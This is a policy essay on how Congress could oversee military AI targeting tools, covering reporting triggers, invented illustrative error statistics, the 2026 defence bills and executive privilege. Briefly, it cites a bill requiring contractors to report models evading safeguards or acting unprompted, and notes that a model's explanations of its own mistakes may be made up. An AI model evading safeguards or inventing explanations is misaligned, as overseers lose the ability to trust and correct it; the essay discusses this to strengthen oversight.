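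A notice of new uses would cover systems that agencies acquire for one purpose and later use for another. For example, an agency might buy a language model to summarise reports, and a targeting cell might later use it to rank buildings for attack. The military has already used general-purpose chatbots in this work. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer stated in a sworn declaration in June 2026 that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to workflows in the Maven Smart System during the Iran war.

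Congress needs a clear account of how an AI system is already used to recognise a new use. O'Keefe suggests that a proposal to deploy AI should state who may operate the system, which uses are allowed or prohibited, and what modifications the agency may make. Even with that account, Congress could miss a gradual change. Analysts may begin by reading a model's summaries as background and end up relying on them, without anyone deciding on a new use. A tool's output can also grow from 10 nominations a day to 1,000 while its job stays the same, leaving the same reviewers a hundredth of the time for each. Congress could treat a large increase in volume, perhaps tenfold, as a new use.

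Software can also change while its job stays the same. The committees could not read a notice about every update. O'Keefe would let agencies maintain a system, improve its interface and strengthen its security without asking. Agencies should notify the committees when a model is retrained or replaced with one from a new supplier, because it may make different mistakes. In doubtful cases, the agency could run the old and new versions on the same test images and report any change in error rates above a stated size. It should compare error rates for each type of target, since a new model could make fewer errors overall but confuse buses with launchers more often.

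But a model can start to fail without changing. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow, according to Just Security. If a unit kept using the same model into winter, a law that required notice only of model changes would not require anyone to tell Congress that the model had become much less reliable.

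Waivers are easier to identify because an official has to sign one. Basumallik and colleagues suggest amending section 1061, the law on waiver notices, so that the committees are also told when a waiver lasts longer than expected and regularly updated on any waiver without an end date. The amendment would not help with most targeting software, which has no senior review to waive. Officials can also interpret a safeguard loosely instead of waiving it. For example, a commander could decide that ten seconds of review satisfies a rule requiring "appropriate" human judgment.

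Congress could learn from incident reports about harm that nobody predicted, but it would have to decide whether to define an incident by its cause or its result. In July, the latest reporting on the US strike on a girls' school in Iran indicated that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. No official had publicly blamed AI. If the law covered only AI malfunctions, the Pentagon could reply that there had been none. If it covered any strike that killed civilians after AI had helped select or rank the target, the Pentagon would have to explain what the software did, even if it had worked properly.

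Defining incidents by their results would also cover cases where people relied too much on an answer that looked correct. Just Security found that few of this year's Senate proposals specifically require reports of civilian harm or of such overreliance. But people can only report mistakes they discover. If a reviewer approves a wrong label and US forces bomb an abandoned truck in an empty desert, nobody may ever notice the error.

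### Statistics and an invented example

Periodic statistics best answer Patel's objection because they are due on a set date, so officials do not have to identify a triggering event first. FISA surveillance reports already work this way. For an AI system, the figures could include how many recommendations it made, how many of them people rejected, how long people took to decide, and how many recommendations later proved wrong.

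To illustrate the difference, suppose a tool nominates 1,000 targets a day for 30 days, or 30,000 in all. Human reviewers reject 5 per cent and approve the remaining 28,500. Investigators later find that 2 per cent of the approved targets, or 570, were wrong. A pace of 1,000 targets a day is high but plausible. According to the Pentagon's sworn declaration, US forces struck 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the Iran war, or 500 a day.

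If the law treated each approval as an event, the Pentagon would send Congress 28,500 notices that month, or 950 a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 2,375 hours, so the committees would need about 15 full-time staff for that alone. They would learn little, because the Pentagon would send each notice before anyone knew whether the target was wrong, and the 570 mistakes would look the same as the other 27,930 approvals.

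One monthly report could contain the following figures, which are also invented.

| | Desert | Cities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets nominated | 24,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| Rejected by reviewers | 1,380 (5.8%) | 120 (2%) | 1,500 (5%) |
| Approved | 22,620 | 5,880 | 28,500 |
| Approved but later found wrong | 276 (1.2%) | 294 (5%) | 570 (2%) |
| Average review time | 3 minutes | 40 seconds | 2 minutes 32 seconds |

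The breakdown is more worrying than the totals, which look fairly reassuring. Cities account for a fifth of the nominations and more than half of the mistakes. Reviewers also spent the least time on city targets and rejected the smallest share of them, although mistakes there are more likely to kill civilians. A committee could ask the Pentagon to add reviewers for city targets or stop using the tool in cities until it improved.

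The report would also need to give the reasons for rejections, because the 5 per cent rejection rate alone does not show what share of the tool's mistakes the reviewers caught. If all 1,500 rejected targets were the tool's mistakes, it made 2,070 mistakes and the reviewers caught 72 per cent of them. But if 1,000 of those targets were correctly identified and rejected for other reasons, such as civilians nearby, the tool made 1,070 mistakes and the reviewers caught 500, or 47 per cent.

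The error count depends on how hard investigators looked. Checking all 28,500 targets might be impossible, but they could check a random tenth. If they found 57 mistakes among those 2,850 targets, the best estimate for the whole month would still be 570, with a likely range of about 430 to 710. The report should include the sampling method, because an agency that checked only the easy cases would find fewer mistakes. It should also include the number of approved targets that US forces struck, since not all 570 mistakes would have led to attacks.

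A monthly report would be too slow for a strike that killed a busload of people, so the Pentagon would still have to send an incident notice within days. Reporting the rejection rate could also distort it, because reviewers who knew Congress was watching might reject a few doubtful targets each day to make it look healthy. The error rate would be harder for them to influence, as long as people outside their unit did the checking.

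### Defining high-risk AI

A reporting requirement gives officials a reason to describe their systems as something it doesn't cover. Presidents avoided the War Powers clock by not citing the clause that starts it. An agency could similarly avoid reporting a targeting tool by calling it "decision support" or "analytics".

Definitions based on technology are the easiest to evade. For example, a law on autonomous weapons does not cover a system in which a person presses a button a thousand times a day. CSIS's proposal to count targeting software as a weapon would close only this gap.

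Congress could classify systems by what would happen if their output were wrong and nobody noticed. A system would be high-risk if such an error could kill someone, deprive someone of liberty, or start a conflict, whatever the agency called it. The agency would have to assess the risk as if no human reviewed the output. Otherwise, it could make any tool low-risk by having someone approve its recommendations, even if that person had only four seconds for each.

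The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which accompanied the Biden memorandum, also sorted AI uses by their risks, including those to national security and international norms. Any such test leaves room for judgment, so Congress could combine it with a list of uses that always count. Gillibrand's bill takes this approach by naming five categories, including AI that supports lethal targeting. The Secretary of Defense could add to the list but not shorten it.

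Congress has already guarded against one kind of relabelling. Section 1061, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, also applies to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot escape it by replacing the directive. A reporting law could add a check on borderline cases by requiring each agency to keep a list of the systems it judged to be just below the threshold, with a sentence of reasons for each, and requiring its inspector general to examine a sample.

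O'Keefe warns that an overly broad definition would hamper the government's ability to function. Just Security gives the example of an analyst who uses AI to search satellite images and then verifies the results, which seems to add little risk even if the images later inform targeting. This tool might still count as high-risk under a test that ignores human review. Congress could limit the burden by requiring only an inventory entry and annual figures for such tools, while reserving full reports for tools that nominate or rank targets.

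Virginia Law Weekly reported Lederman's doubt about treating AI differently from other secret techniques. A test based on consequences also partly answers that doubt, because it depends on what a mistake would do, not on how advanced the software is. If a unit drew up 1,000 targets a day by hand, Congress would have just as much reason to want to know its error rate.

### What the report should say

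A useful report would cover the tool's purpose, its legal basis, the role people play, test results, known failures, the contractor's role and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. Officials could address all seven subjects without telling Congress anything useful, so the law should require details that someone could check. The table gives invented answers for a tool that looks for missile launchers.

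| Subject | Too vague to check | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Supports targeting" | Finds mobile launchers in drone video, a search that took analysts six hours by hand |
| Legal basis | "Consistent with applicable law" | Names the legal authority for the operation and attaches the legal review |
| Human role | "Appropriate human judgment" | Two analysts watch the original video, and either can reject the target |
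| Test results | "99 per cent accurate" | In desert trials, 170 of 200 flagged vehicles were launchers; nobody has tested it in cities |
| Known failures | "Performance may vary" | Often mistakes fuel tankers for launchers at dusk |
| Contractor's role | "Industry support" | The named company trained the model and needs the unit's consent to update it |
| Remaining risk | "Benefits outweigh risks" | The under secretary accepts the false alarms because a second sensor confirms each target, and will withdraw the tool if over 3 per cent of approved targets prove wrong |

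The report should give the AI's test results alongside how well people did the same task, and say which conditions the testers left out. Maven's early score of 60 per cent on tanks is more informative beside the analysts' 84 per cent, and its score in snow would be more useful to a commander in Norway than either.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that companies record their assessments on a standard model card, a short summary of a model's tests and limits, before they win a contract. Cards in the same format would help committees compare tools. A card describes the model as the company tested it, but a unit may use it in other terrain or set it to flag more vehicles, so officials would still have to add results from where the unit uses it.

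Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants the law to give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence. It worries that a person with less time would merely rubber-stamp the attack. Five seconds may be enough to stop an obvious mistake, but not to watch a video and look for a second source. Congress would learn more from actual review times, including those on the busiest days, than from a statement that a unit had met the minimum.

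The report should also name the people responsible for approving and operating the tool. The White House already holds commanders and agency heads accountable in NSPM-11, so this would add little to what the executive branch requires of itself.

An AI report to Congress should cover contractors separately because officials may depend on them for the facts. The Miller Center's excerpt from Deeks's book cites reports that some companies working on programmes such as Maven sold the Pentagon unremarkable technology by describing it in military language. The report to Congress should identify which results come from the contractor's own tests and which from the government's. It should also state what officials know and don't know about where the training data came from.

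Only an official can supply the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. Deeks's Determination would include a conclusion that the benefits outweigh the risks, but a committee cannot test that conclusion without the reasoning behind it. In the hypothetical month of targeting, the official would have to explain why 294 mistakes in cities were acceptable and why more reviewers could not have prevented them. If the agency also states in advance the error rate at which it would stop using the tool, Congress has a specific limit to enforce.

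An agency could send the full account when it first deploys a system, and later notices would cover only what had changed. Basumallik and colleagues favour regular briefings on AI but urge Congress to remember how much of officials' time they take. Most of the monthly figures could come from the system's logs, and O'Keefe suggests that other AI systems might automate some reporting, although people would still have to check the results.

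### When nobody can explain an output

Sometimes investigators will have every record of a mistaken strike and still not know why the model selected that target. Deeks thinks Congress should ask for the system's explanation anyway. If officials expect the question, she said in the podcast interview, they will make sure beforehand that their systems can produce some answer. She accepts that such answers may be made up. Her interviewer, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, pointed out that people make up explanations too, sometimes without knowing it. Deeks replied that Congress can keep questioning a Treasury secretary whose answers seem unreasonable, which might be harder with a machine.

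A report should therefore present a model's explanation of a mistake as another output of the model, not as its cause. Officials can still report which images and data the model received, which version was running and what score it gave the target. They can add what the reviewer saw, how long the review took and what other evidence supported the strike.

Engineers can also run experiments if the agency has kept the data and the exact version of the model. Suppose the model labelled a bus as a launcher in a dark image. Engineers could rerun the image, then brighten it and see whether the label changed. If it did, they would have found a condition in which the model is unreliable, even though they could not explain its computation. Analysts could then search the logs for other targets that reviewers had approved from dark images and check those. A language model may give a different answer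 each time, so engineers would need to repeat the request many times and report how often the mistake appeared.

All of this requires agencies to keep records. Just Security found that this year's Senate bills give little guidance on what agencies must keep to reconstruct a decision that AI influenced. A reporting law could require them to keep the inputs, the model version and a record of the reviewer's actions for a fixed period, long enough for an investigation to begin.

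Congress can also act without an explanation. Deeks imagines an official who tells a hearing that a system found a missile site in the mountains, but that its mistakes also led the military to bomb a village. Congress could cut off the system's funding until it reached a particular level of accuracy. To choose that level sensibly, members would need to know how often the system was wrong in the places where the military used it, and how often analysts were wrong without it.

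## What would the bills of 2026 change?

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, clashed over whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its model. The dispute reached the courts, and some members of Congress began drafting their own limits.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, defense secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept similar wording, and the company refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", and the Pentagon soon ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's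 *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post, draws this account from the later court opinion.

Hegseth relied on a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude products that endanger government systems. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk.

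On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with one by a federal court in California on a parallel designation. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

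Even if Anthropic wins, a contractor's limits are a weak substitute for law. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". If one company refuses a task, the military can give it to another company's model.

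The courts also have a narrow role in this. The appeals judges decided whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier under a law Congress had written, not whether the military should use AI to choose whom to kill. The Pentagon's own position gives Congress the largest role, because a contract for any lawful use allows whatever Congress has not forbidden.

### Where the defence bill stands

Most of the proposed limits are in versions of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. According to MeriTalk, the House Armed Services Committee approved its version in June by 44 votes to 12, and the Senate committee approved its own by 18 to 9. The full House then passed its bill by only 216 to 212, largely along party lines, as Williams (2026) reported in July in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*.

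On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on their committee's June bill and the bill the House had passed. The House released a text the same day. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two sides had not resolved all their differences. Both chambers still had to pass the same bill and send it to the President, so none of the AI provisions was law yet.

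The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) again includes the year's intelligence authorisation act, as Division F, so new rules for the military and the intelligence agencies would pass or fail together. The bill's research part has a section on operational autonomy for unmanned surface vessels, such as the Navy drone boat imagined earlier, and another that calls for a plan and report on drone-centred reconnaissance units. Both sections mainly concern building and fielding autonomous systems.

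The proposals on human judgment, targeting software and AI incidents come from the committee versions, which Arms Control Today and Basumallik and colleagues analysed in the summer, before the negotiations. The December text may keep, change or drop these proposals.

### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee took most of its language from a bill that two Democrats, Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, introduced on 8 June. Arms Control Today reports that the Republican majority accepted it into the base text, along with substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, and its summary says its bill would permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems.

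The text would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law, including its senior reviews and its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon could no longer remove those rules by rewriting its own policy. Commanders and operators would also have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the text to the contract dispute. The text would ban the military from using AI to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment, or to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Anthropic had tried to impose similar limits by contract, though its weapons rule was stricter because it excluded lethal autonomous warfare altogether. On surveillance, Arms Control Today found the committee's protections less specific than those in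 other Democratic senators' bills.

Two of the requirements would produce evidence that outside overseers need. Systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would have to set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If an analyst noticed before a strike that a supposed missile launcher was a bus, the near miss could go into the repository. A committee could then see how often human review prevented such mistakes, which a list of mistaken strikes would not show.

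Recording the logic of an opaque model could be difficult, though, and a unit might comply by saving the model's own explanation, which might be invented. Congress could prevent this by specifying which records it wants.

The larger weakness is that the records and the repository would stay in the Pentagon. Arms Control Today describes no requirement to send either to Congress. Committees could ask for them, but Senate staff saw the CIA's interrogation cables only after a press revelation. If Congress received a regular summary of the repository, and cleared staff could read the entries behind it, it would not have to wait for a scandal to get this information.

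The committee can make funding depend on a report, as it does in section 802 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), which limits funding until the Pentagon reports on how it buys software. Only sections outside the bill's AI group directly change what Congress is told about operations. Section 1071 covers notification of sensitive military operations, and section 1607 covers quarterly reporting on cyber operations. Another section would repeal some existing reporting requirements.

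Two less prominent sections might help officials answer Congress's questions. Section 1650 concerns sourcing requirements for AI outputs. Section 1652 concerns a "functional bill of materials" for AI, which would normally mean a list of a system's components. If an intelligence summary contained a mistake, this information could help an analyst trace it to the document or model it came from.

The Senate text would also have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request for this year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today. That cut might leave the office with few results worth sending to Congress.

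The nuclear ban would forbid using AI or autonomous technology for any decision to start "the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", a restriction that members of both parties had proposed in 2023. It would not forbid using AI to help choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. A President could therefore make the launch decision without AI, as the ban requires, while relying on a list of targets that software had drawn up. Congress would not learn from the ban alone how much the President had relied on that list.

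### The House committee's text

The House committee's bill would leave more of the detail to the Pentagon. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it would require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within a year of the bill becoming law, with procedures to identify the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end an autonomous system's use of force. A congressional committee would then know whom to question after a mistake.

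Its biggest change concerns software that recommends targets. The current directive either does not cover this software or exempts it from senior review. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the Pentagon would have to set guidelines for AI that influences decisions about using force. The guidelines would cover "operational planning, target development, weaponeering [matching weapons to targets], or engagement recommendation". The Maven Smart System performs several of these tasks.

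Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research group, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He said planners in the Iran war asked AI which targets were worth attacking as well as how to attack them. Planning normally involves many specialists who check one another's work. Clark thinks that AI may consider the same factors but that people can rarely tell how it reached its decision.

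Under the House text, Congress would receive at least one explanation of why officials chose particular rules for targeting software, because the 2024 NDAA already requires the Pentagon to give reasons for changing the directive.

Under the bills, Congress would not necessarily learn how any one tool performed. The annual report on autonomous weapons would still leave out Maven, and waiver notices would help only if the new guidelines included a review that officials could waive. To get regular reports on targeting tools, Congress would have to amend the reporting laws as well as the directive.

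The House timetable is also slow. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the Pentagon would have until the end of December 2027 to comply. That is almost 16 months after the President's deadline for updating the directive. The Pentagon could update the directive to meet the President's order and then have to revise it again to satisfy Congress.

A House subcommittee's draft also included an "AI Incident and Vulnerability Reporting Program" (section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee print), which Basumallik and colleagues describe as reporting within the Pentagon. An operator who saw a model behave strangely could tell the people able to fix it, and other units could learn from the problem. This would be useful, but it would be another internal check unless Congress also received the results.

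### The separate bills

Several Democratic senators introduced their own bills in the weeks before the Senate committee finished its work. Gillibrand's would do the most to inform Congress directly. As discussed earlier, it would require notice 15 days before the military first deploys a category of high-consequence AI. It is the only one of the main proposals that would clearly warn members while they could still object.

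The other bills focus on how the military builds and uses weapons. Kelly's *S. 4682* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set requirements for human judgment when autonomous weapons use force. He also added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the defence bill, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Adam Schiff of California proposed design and safety requirements in the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or S. 4697 (U.S. Senate, 2026). His bill also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon exempts from its senior reviews. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced another bill on military AI.

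In October, Gillibrand joined Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who had asked about the AI Futures Steering Committee, on a bill aimed at the companies. Vincent reports that contractors with AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to tell the Pentagon about their security practices, who can access their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and any concerning behaviour by their models, such as evading safeguards or acting without being prompted.

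A company would have 72 hours after discovering a national security incident, such as the theft of its weights, to report it. For worrying model behaviour or a serious vulnerability, it would have seven days after discovering that the problem was "material". A company could therefore spend weeks deciding whether strange behaviour was material before the seven days began. It would also have to certify at least every 90 days that the information it had already provided was still accurate and complete.

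The Senate committee's June bill already had a section on "insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance" for large AI contractors, so the idea did not depend on a standalone bill passing. Either way, the companies would report to the defense secretary. The defense committees might never learn that a model on the Pentagon's networks had evaded its safeguards, even if the Pentagon found out within a week.

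The table separates what the Pentagon would receive or keep from what would reach Congress under the main proposals.

| Proposal | Information the Pentagon would receive or keep | Information Congress would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's NDAA text | Target-selection records and an incident repository | No regular report described |
| House committee's NDAA text | Reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Reasons for changes to Directive 3000.09, under the 2024 law |
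| Gillibrand's June bill | Details of high-consequence AI | Notice 15 days before the first deployment in a category |
| Banks and Gillibrand's October bill | Contractors' reports on security, incidents and model behaviour | No regular report described |

Suppose a large contractor's targeting model mislabels a bus, a reviewer approves the strike and the passengers die. The Senate text could preserve the image and the model's score, and the House text could identify the officer responsible. If the contractor traced the mistake to a serious flaw in its model, the October bill would require it to tell the Pentagon within seven days. Gillibrand's June bill would have required advance notice to Congress only if the model was the first tool of its category. As described, none of these measures would guarantee that a congressional committee learned of the mistake.

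### Would the rules be too rigid?

Supporters argue that the military is adopting AI faster than it is adopting safeguards. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Banks instead defended their October bill on the grounds that foreign adversaries are trying to steal American technology and the Pentagon cannot stop insider threats it cannot see. His argument may appeal to members who want the military to use more AI. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal research institute, calls for the NDAA to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations.

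Distrust has also grown between Congress and the executive branch. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, July 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. Members who doubt that the Pentagon will answer their questions voluntarily have more reason to write reporting requirements into law.

Hegseth argued in his AI strategy memo of 9 January, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. Defence officials also argue that the military needs AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. If a law required a safeguard that later models made unnecessary, American units might lose time in every engagement until Congress changed the law.

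Even people who favour oversight share some of this concern. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". But he expected Congress to have trouble loosening restrictions promptly as the technology improved.

The objection is strongest against the Senate committee's design rules, which would require particular features, such as fail-safes that return control to a person, and could be changed only by another law. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the text does not directly address the directive's waivers for urgent military needs. If the new standards left no room for waivers, a commander could lose a way to field a weapon quickly in a crisis. If officials bypassed the standards without formally issuing a waiver, Congress might not get the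 notice that section 1061 now requires.

The House approach is more flexible because officials could keep revising the directive, but they could also weaken it. The House's broad wording might create extra work for the Pentagon, because software that "materially" influences a decision to use force could include a weather model that affects the timing of an air strike. Unless the Pentagon focused its guidelines on tools whose mistakes could put people at risk, its staff would spend their time writing rules for weather models.

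Rigidity is a weaker argument against reporting requirements than against restrictions. If Congress required the military to report near misses every quarter, the law would not prescribe a particular design, and commanders could still change their models and safeguards between reports. The reports would take staff time and need protection from leaks, but they could also show members of Congress when a restriction had become useless.

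Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a detailed law could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to revisit it. An expiry date would limit the damage from a bad rule, but a good rule could also lapse if Congress missed the deadline. Congress could apply the expiry date only to the design rules and make the record-keeping permanent. If the design rules expired, investigators would still have records from before and after.

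## How far can Congress compel the President to report?

A reporting requirement helps Congress only if the executive obeys it, and Presidents of both parties have claimed a constitutional right to withhold some of what Congress demands. The Constitution does not settle whether they have that right. It requires the President to give Congress information on the state of the Union "from time to time" and requires a regular public account of government spending, but it does not mention reports on secret military work, so each branch argues from its other powers.

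### Congress's powers

Congress alone can appropriate money, declare war and raise armed forces, and it makes the rules that govern those forces. It pays for military AI, can decide who may buy it and can regulate the people who use it. Members who must vote on next year's funding for a targeting tool have good reason to ask how often it made errors this year.

Recent rulings favour Congress on spending disclosure. In 2022 Congress required the White House budget office to publish its decisions on when agencies may spend their funds. The office took the website down in March 2025, and the Justice Department argued that the law infringed the President's authority to withhold privileged information. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) disagreed, holding that Congress has "sweeping authority" to require such disclosure. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court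 in Washington, refused to suspend that ruling and wrote that congressional power over appropriations is "at its zenith". The appeals court heard the full appeal on 13 October 2026, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center (2026), which filed a brief defending the law. Because the case concerns spending data meant for the public, a ruling for disclosure would help Congress less in a dispute over a secret weapon.

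Congress also has an implied power to investigate. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), a banker whose brother had been attorney general ignored a Senate subpoena, and the Supreme Court held that the Senate could compel him to testify. The Court reasoned that Congress cannot legislate wisely without information, and that "mere requests" for it often fail. The power extends to any subject on which Congress could legislate, as a Congressional Research Service lawyer explained in testimony (Stiff, 2023, *Breaking the Logjam Part 3*), so it plainly covers military AI.

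The Supreme Court set limits on this power in *Trump v. Mazars USA, LLP* (2020). House committees had subpoenaed President Trump's personal financial records from his accountants and banks. The Court said that Congress needs a valid legislative purpose and may not put someone on trial or expose private affairs for the sake of exposure. Because the records were a President's, it also told the lower courts to consider whether Congress could get the information elsewhere and whether it had asked for more than it needed.

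These limits should seldom affect an AI reporting law, which would require the Pentagon's records, not the President's personal papers. Such a law also has a firmer basis than a subpoena, which a single committee can issue, because a law needs the approval of both chambers and either the President's agreement or enough votes to override a veto.

### The President's powers

The President commands the armed forces and conducts diplomacy. Executive branch lawyers infer from this that Congress cannot direct a particular operation, and that a reporting requirement interferes with command if it delays or exposes an attack. The argument is strongest during fighting. For example, if a law required two weeks' notice before a cyber unit used a new tool, the unit could not use that tool immediately against hackers who were shutting down a power grid.

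Presidents also claim executive privilege, a right to withhold some information from Congress and the courts. The Constitution does not mention it, but the Supreme Court recognised it in *United States v. Nixon* (1974). President Nixon lost that case because prosecutors needed his tapes for a criminal trial, but the Court also said that military and diplomatic secrets deserve more deference than a President's other conversations.

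Executive privilege includes several separate claims, three of which matter for AI. The state secrets privilege protects military, diplomatic and national security information. The presidential communications privilege protects advice to the President, and the deliberative process privilege protects discussions within agencies before a decision. Congress accepts a narrower version of executive privilege than Presidents do, and disputes whether the deliberative process privilege applies to Congress at all.

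Even if that privilege applies, Congress would still have access to much of what it needs. A House committee sued for documents about Operation Fast and Furious, a failed investigation into gun trafficking. Under the district court's test, as Stiff describes it, the privilege does not cover purely factual material or documents that merely explain a decision already made. The Pentagon could therefore use the privilege to withhold an engineer's memo arguing against deploying a targeting tool, but not the tool's error rate or an official's final reasons for deploying it. To withhold those, it would have to claim that they were state secrets. No court appears to have ruled on such a claim in a dispute between Congress and the executive.

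Papers that went to the President are harder to obtain. In 1974 the appeals court in Washington refused to enforce a Senate committee's subpoena for Nixon's tapes, partly because another committee already had copies. The court also reasoned that lawmaking depends more on predicting a law's effects than on reconstructing past events precisely. An executive lawyer could make that second argument against a request for everything a President heard before one mistaken strike. Congress therefore has another reason to let Cabinet officials sign most of the AI Determinations that Deeks proposes, since fewer of the papers behind them would be advice to the President.

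### What *Egan* decided

Executive branch lawyers often cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) to support executive control over secrets. Thomas Egan's job on the Navy's Trident submarine required a security clearance. In 1983 the Navy denied him one and therefore dismissed him. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an executive agency that hears federal employees' complaints. The Supreme Court held, five to three, that the statute governing his appeal did not let the board review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance.

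In his majority opinion, Justice Harry Blackmun went beyond the statute and wrote that the President's authority to control access to national security information comes primarily from the Constitution and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". Later in the opinion, he wrote that courts hesitate to intrude on military and national security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

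The disagreement is about which of these passages matters more. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, argues that the case does not limit Congress. The Court had agreed to decide only what a statute meant, and the dispute was between two executive agencies. Fisher reads the first passage to mean that a President may act when Congress has said nothing, but not that he may act against a law.

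The opposing argument is that Congress cannot take away by statute a power that the Constitution gives the President. Fisher cites the legal writers James A. Baker and James E. Baker for this view, along with a series of official letters. In 2007, for example, Attorney General Michael Mukasey told the Speaker of the House that national security information "is subject to the President's constitutional control". The Justice Department (1988) had similarly argued in a Supreme Court brief, the same year as *Egan*, that the President decides who needs to know a particular piece of information. Blackmun also doubted that outsiders without expertise could judge the risk of trusting someone with secrets, a doubt that might apply to a committee as well as to a personnel board.

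Lower courts have not resolved this. Fisher found more than 180 decisions that referred to *Egan* by 2009. Some quoted its language on deference to the President but omitted the exception for Congress. More recently, in *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland*, Judge Katsas held that *Egan* barred an FBI employee from suing over a revoked clearance, even on a claim of discrimination. This broad reading limits judicial review, not Congress's power to impose requirements.

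Fisher was writing for the Law Library of Congress, so both sides have argued for their own branch. His reading of what the Court decided is still the stronger one, because the case did not involve a law requiring disclosure to Congress. Such a law could perhaps go too far, for instance by demanding the names of the CIA's informants. A report on how often a model misclassifies buses as missile launchers need not come near that limit.

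### When a President defies a reporting law

Courts usually resolve conflicts between a President and a statute under *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. In a separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson argued that a President's power depends on what Congress has done, and he described three situations.

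The President's legal position is strongest when Congress has authorised the action. The covert action law lets the President notify only the Gang of Eight in extraordinary circumstances, so a President who does this has both congressional and presidential authority. When Congress has been silent, the outcome is uncertain and depends heavily on the circumstances. A refusal to show Congress the classified annex to NSPM-11 would probably fall into this second category, because no law clearly entitles members to see it.

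A President's power is weakest when the President acts against a law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *OLC* (2021), the President wins in that case only by showing that the Constitution gives the President exclusive power over the matter. Suppose the Pentagon waives the senior review of an armed drone boat, and the President forbids the Pentagon to send the notice that section 1061 requires. The President would have to argue that Congress cannot require even a written notice 30 days later, although Congress paid for the boat and makes rules for the Navy.

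Presidents occasionally win such cases. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law on how passports describe the birthplace of Americans born in Jerusalem, because only the President can recognise foreign states. But the majority rejected the government's broader claim that earlier cases gave the President exclusive authority over diplomatic relations.

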